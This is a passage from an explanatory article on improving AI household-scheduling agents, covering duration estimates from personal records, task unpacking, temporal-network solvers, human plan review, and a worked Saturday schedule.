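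For travel, a planner can get times from a map service or from the person's own past journeys. Li, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *TrajGenAgent*, used past journeys in a system that generates realistic days for simulated people. A model first writes a sequence of activities, with the person's earlier days as examples. Ordinary code then picks a place for each activity and calculates the journey:

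travel time in minutes = 60 × distance in km ÷ usual speed in km/h

The distance is a straight line, which would normally make journeys look too short. But the person's usual speed is calculated from the time between their earlier visits, so it already allows for detours and waiting at bus stops.

Next, the model generates a duration for each activity. Its prompt includes how long the person usually spends on that activity, how much of the day is left and what else they still have to do. If the answer is malformed or doesn't fit into the remaining time, the program prompts the model again, and if that fails, it uses the person's usual duration for that activity.

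Li, Tran and colleagues show how to connect records to a model, but not that the resulting durations are accurate. They simulated the people and compared the overall spread of durations, rather than checking individual estimates against actual times. Even on that measure, a rival model specially trained on the same movement data did better.

In the study, a fixed program that requested a place and a time for every activity never missed a step on days with seven activities. When the same model, Qwen2.5-32B, decided when to request them, it completed all the steps on only 9.8% of days. Qwen2.5-32B is small and no longer new, so current agents probably do better. Still, a household planner should look up the person's records automatically every time rather than let the model decide when to do so.

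### Splitting a task into parts

When there is no record of how long a task has taken before, splitting it into steps can reveal some that the estimate left out. A model that allows 15 minutes for posting a parcel might mention the walk to the post office and back if asked to list the steps. Psychologists distinguish between unpacking, in which people think of the parts and then estimate the whole, and summing, in which they estimate each part and add up the results.

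Both methods tend to produce longer estimates, but not always more accurate ones. Roy and colleagues review studies in which unpacking generally lengthened estimates, though in a few it had no effect. They also describe experiments in which summing reduced the error when people would otherwise have underestimated a task, but made estimates too long when they were already about right.

In their own experiment, people's separate estimates for the song, news report and questionnaire added up to about 19% more than the three had taken. Asked moments later about the whole session, the same people gave a figure about 15% too short. Neither approach was clearly better, though people were recalling time rather than planning it, and the session also included time for instructions.

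Time estimates also depend on which parts of a task the question mentions. Hadjichristidis, Summers and Thomas, in *Unpacking Estimates of Task Duration*, asked 152 students how long it would take to format a dictionary entry. Estimates were shorter when the question mentioned italics and bold, which are quick to add, than when it mentioned no parts. Estimates were longest when it mentioned special phonetic characters, though not clearly longer than when it mentioned no parts. In another of their experiments, mentioning parts people would have thought of anyway made no difference.

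If models respond similarly, "groceries, including paying at the till" could get a shorter estimate than "groceries", while "groceries, including the walk both ways" could get a longer one. Adding up estimates for each part could also make a model's total far too long, as in the earlier example of one cleaning job split into sixteen small ones. It may be safer to use the list of parts only to check for omissions, then get the travel time from a map and make a single estimate for the rest.

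Planning backwards from the deadline is another technique that takes little effort. In four experiments by Wiese and colleagues, people who listed their steps from last to first predicted later finishing times than people who planned forwards or in no set order. In the one experiment that recorded when people finished, the backward planners' predictions were also less biased. But people predicted when they would finish, not how many hours they would work, so the technique wouldn't necessarily correct a wrong estimate of how long the groceries take. It's also unclear whether asking a model to plan backwards would have the same effect.

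### Checking the times with a solver

Even when the durations are accurate, the activities have to fit together, and a solver can check this more reliably than a language model can. The model only has to turn the request into constraints, as in the replanning method for disrupted trips.

A simple temporal network is a common way to write the constraints. Its points are moments, such as the start and end of each task, and each constraint limits the time between two moments. For example, "cooking takes at least 60 minutes" means that cooking must end at least 60 minutes after it starts.

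Suppose a neighbour can drive the person to the supermarket at 10:15, the trip takes 60 minutes, and lunch takes another 60 and has to be ready by noon. To look for a contradiction, the solver can start at nine o'clock, jump to the latest allowed end of lunch and work back:

| Constraint | Step (min) | Latest possible time |
|---|---|---|
| Lunch is ready by noon | +180 | 12:00 |
| Cooking takes at least 60 minutes | −60 | 11:00 |
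| Cooking starts after the groceries | 0 | 11:00 |
| Groceries take at least 60 minutes | −60 | 10:00 |
| The lift leaves 75 minutes after nine | −75 | 8:45 |

The steps form a loop that starts and ends at nine o'clock, so their total should be zero or more, but it is −15 minutes. Nine o'clock would have to come at least 15 minutes before itself, so no schedule can satisfy all the constraints. A loop with a negative total always means the constraints contradict each other, and standard shortest-path algorithms can find such a loop quickly even in a large network.

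With the model's original guess of 45 minutes for the groceries, the total is zero, and the solver accepts the plan. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, and only the duration differs.

A simple temporal network also needs the order of the tasks as input. It can't represent "do the bathroom before or after the groceries, but not at the same time", so a planner usually combines it with a search through the possible orders.

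SynthCorp, a Google system from November 2026 (Zhang, Garg and colleagues, 2026), uses such a network to correct times proposed by a model. It simulates a company's events, such as daily sales and weekly stock checks, to create test databases. The model proposes a start time and duration for each event. The solver then works in chronological order, calculating the range of times still possible for each start and finish. If a proposed time falls within its range, the solver keeps it. If not, the solver moves it to the nearest allowed time and updates the ranges for everything that follows.

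In the Saturday example, suppose the groceries end at 10:30 and lunch still takes 60 minutes. Cooking can then start at any time from 10:30 to 11:00. The solver would keep a proposed start of 10:45 but change 11:15 to 11:00. The plan with the 11:00 start is feasible but has no slack, because the solver moves a late task only as far as necessary.

SynthCorp scheduled 2,113 events for seven simulated companies. Automatic checks found that no event type was missing and none recurred at the wrong intervals. Claude Opus 5.5, which Zhang and colleagues used as a judge, found that two of the 177 event types weren't scheduled as the user had instructed. A solver can't prevent such mistakes if the model leaves an instruction out of the constraints or misreads it. Because the companies were simulated, the test couldn't show whether the events' durations were realistic.

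### An early planner for people's days

*Human-Centered Planning* (Li, Kamra and colleagues, 2023) compared how a language model and a solver scheduled ordinary days that included meals, exercise, errands and meetings. It also tested two combinations. In one, a program listed any constraints the model's schedule broke, and the model tried again. In the other, a model suggested typical start and end times before the solver made the schedule.

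They tested the planners on 100 invented people with about ten activities each. The first score in the table is an average of five measures, including whether the schedule contained every activity and kept to the stated times. The second is the share of common-sense expectations, such as breakfast ending before eleven and taking less than an hour, that the schedule broke.

| Planner | Followed the request | Broke common sense |
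|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 92.5% | 13.1% |
| GPT-4 with checks | 97.1% | 12.8% |
| Solver | 99.1% | 29.4% |
| Solver with typical times from a model | 98.8% | 19.1% |

The solver's schedules could satisfy every constraint and still be absurd. One put lunch at 8:30 and dinner at 10:30 in the morning, because no constraint placed dinner in the evening and the solver was set to end the day as early as possible.

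It also resolved contradictions in a risky way, relaxing a conflicting constraint in steps of 15 minutes and dropping it if that wasn't enough. In the example with the lift, a single step could move lunch to 12:15, after the guests have arrived.

One of the model's most common errors was adding activities that weren't in the request, such as "free time". Free time could be useful slack for someone following the schedule, and a planner that removed every unrequested item would remove it too.

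Forty designers, engineers and researchers then planned their own days with a version of each planner, asked for changes and rated the results. They gave the model's schedules a positive rating 70.5% of the time, compared with 40.5% for the solver's. The difference was largest for open-ended requests such as "schedule meal breaks". Neither planner handled more complex requests well, such as leaving at least five minutes between events.

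The sessions lasted about 15 minutes, and the participants didn't carry out their schedules as part of the study, so their ratings show which schedules they liked but not whether the schedules worked. Current models would probably follow the constraints better than GPT-4 did, but the study is still one of the few to compare both approaches on days that real people wanted to plan.

### Asking the person to check the plan

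Another safeguard is to have the person check the schedule before following it. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this approach with 248 people and an agent running on GPT-3.5. The agent wrote a plan for each of six tasks, such as setting alarms, paying a credit card bill and booking a trip to Japan, then carried it out in a simulation. Three of the six plans had flaws.

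Participants were randomly assigned to one of four groups. One group left everything to the agent, one could edit the agent's plans, one could check and correct each action as the agent carried it out, and one could do both. The table shows how often the agent got the correct result on three of the tasks and on average over all six.

| Task | Agent alone | People edited plans | People checked actions | Both |
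|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange (flawed plan) | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Alarms (correct plan) | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Trip to Japan (correct plan) | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| Average of all six tasks | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

Editing the plan helped when it had a flaw people could fix. The currency plan, for example, put two transactions into one step, so the agent carried out only one unless someone split the step. But editing did harm when the plan was already correct, as with the alarms. Checking actions helped most with the trip, where the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request.

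People were bad at telling which plans needed fixing. Among those who couldn't edit the plans, 79% to 97% trusted each flawed plan, about the same as for the correct ones. He and colleagues suggest that the plans' clear, logical structure made them look trustworthy. Editing also made the task more mentally demanding and frustrating, and people who edited plans were less confident in them.

Some of the flaws concerned how this particular agent turned steps into actions, which wouldn't matter in a household timetable. The participants were also checking someone else's tasks, whereas a person planning their own Saturday knows how far away the post office is. But they could still easily skim past the 15 minutes for the parcel if the timetable looks neat. Asking a specific question such as "Does this include the walk?" would probably catch more errors than asking "Does this plan look right?",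 though the study didn't test this.

### Rebuilding the Saturday schedule

A planner can combine these methods to rebuild the original Saturday schedule without the lift from the neighbour. Suppose the person's records show that groceries take 60 minutes and posting a parcel takes 35, including the walk. The other three tasks have no records, so the model's guesses stay. All times are again invented.

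| Task | Original guess (min) | With records (min) | New schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy kitchen | 30 | 30 | 9:00–9:30 |
| Groceries | 45 | 60 | 9:30–10:30 |
| Clean bathroom | 30 | 30 | Another day |
| Post a parcel | 15 | 35 | Monday |
| Cook lunch | 60 | 60 | 10:30–11:30 |
| Total | 180 | 215 | 150, plus 30 of slack |

A solver given the guessed times would have accepted the original plan, because the tasks exactly fill the 180 minutes before noon. With the recorded times, the tasks need 35 minutes more than the person has, so the solver rejects the plan.

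The smallest fix would be to drop the parcel, which brings the total back to exactly 180 minutes. The solver would also accept this plan, even though the plan has no slack. If task times vary as much as in the earlier calculation, lunch would be ready by noon on only about 40% of Saturdays. Dropping the bathroom as well would raise that to about 70%.

To get this result from a solver, the person has to specify the slack, for instance by setting the lunch deadline at 11:30 instead of noon. Cleaning the bathroom instead of the kitchen would also meet that deadline, since both take 30 minutes, so the solver could return either schedule. But the person may not want to cook in a messy kitchen.

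Recording walking time and counter time separately, instead of as a single figure of 35 minutes, could show a way to keep the parcel in the schedule. If the 35 minutes consist of 25 minutes of walking and ten at the counter, and the post office is next door to the supermarket, the person could post the parcel during the shopping trip. The trip would then take 70 minutes instead of 60, which still leaves 20 minutes of slack.

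The hour allotted for lunch is still the model's guess. Lunch took 90 minutes in the first section, and if it takes that long again, the new schedule will have no slack left and the food will be ready just as the guests arrive.
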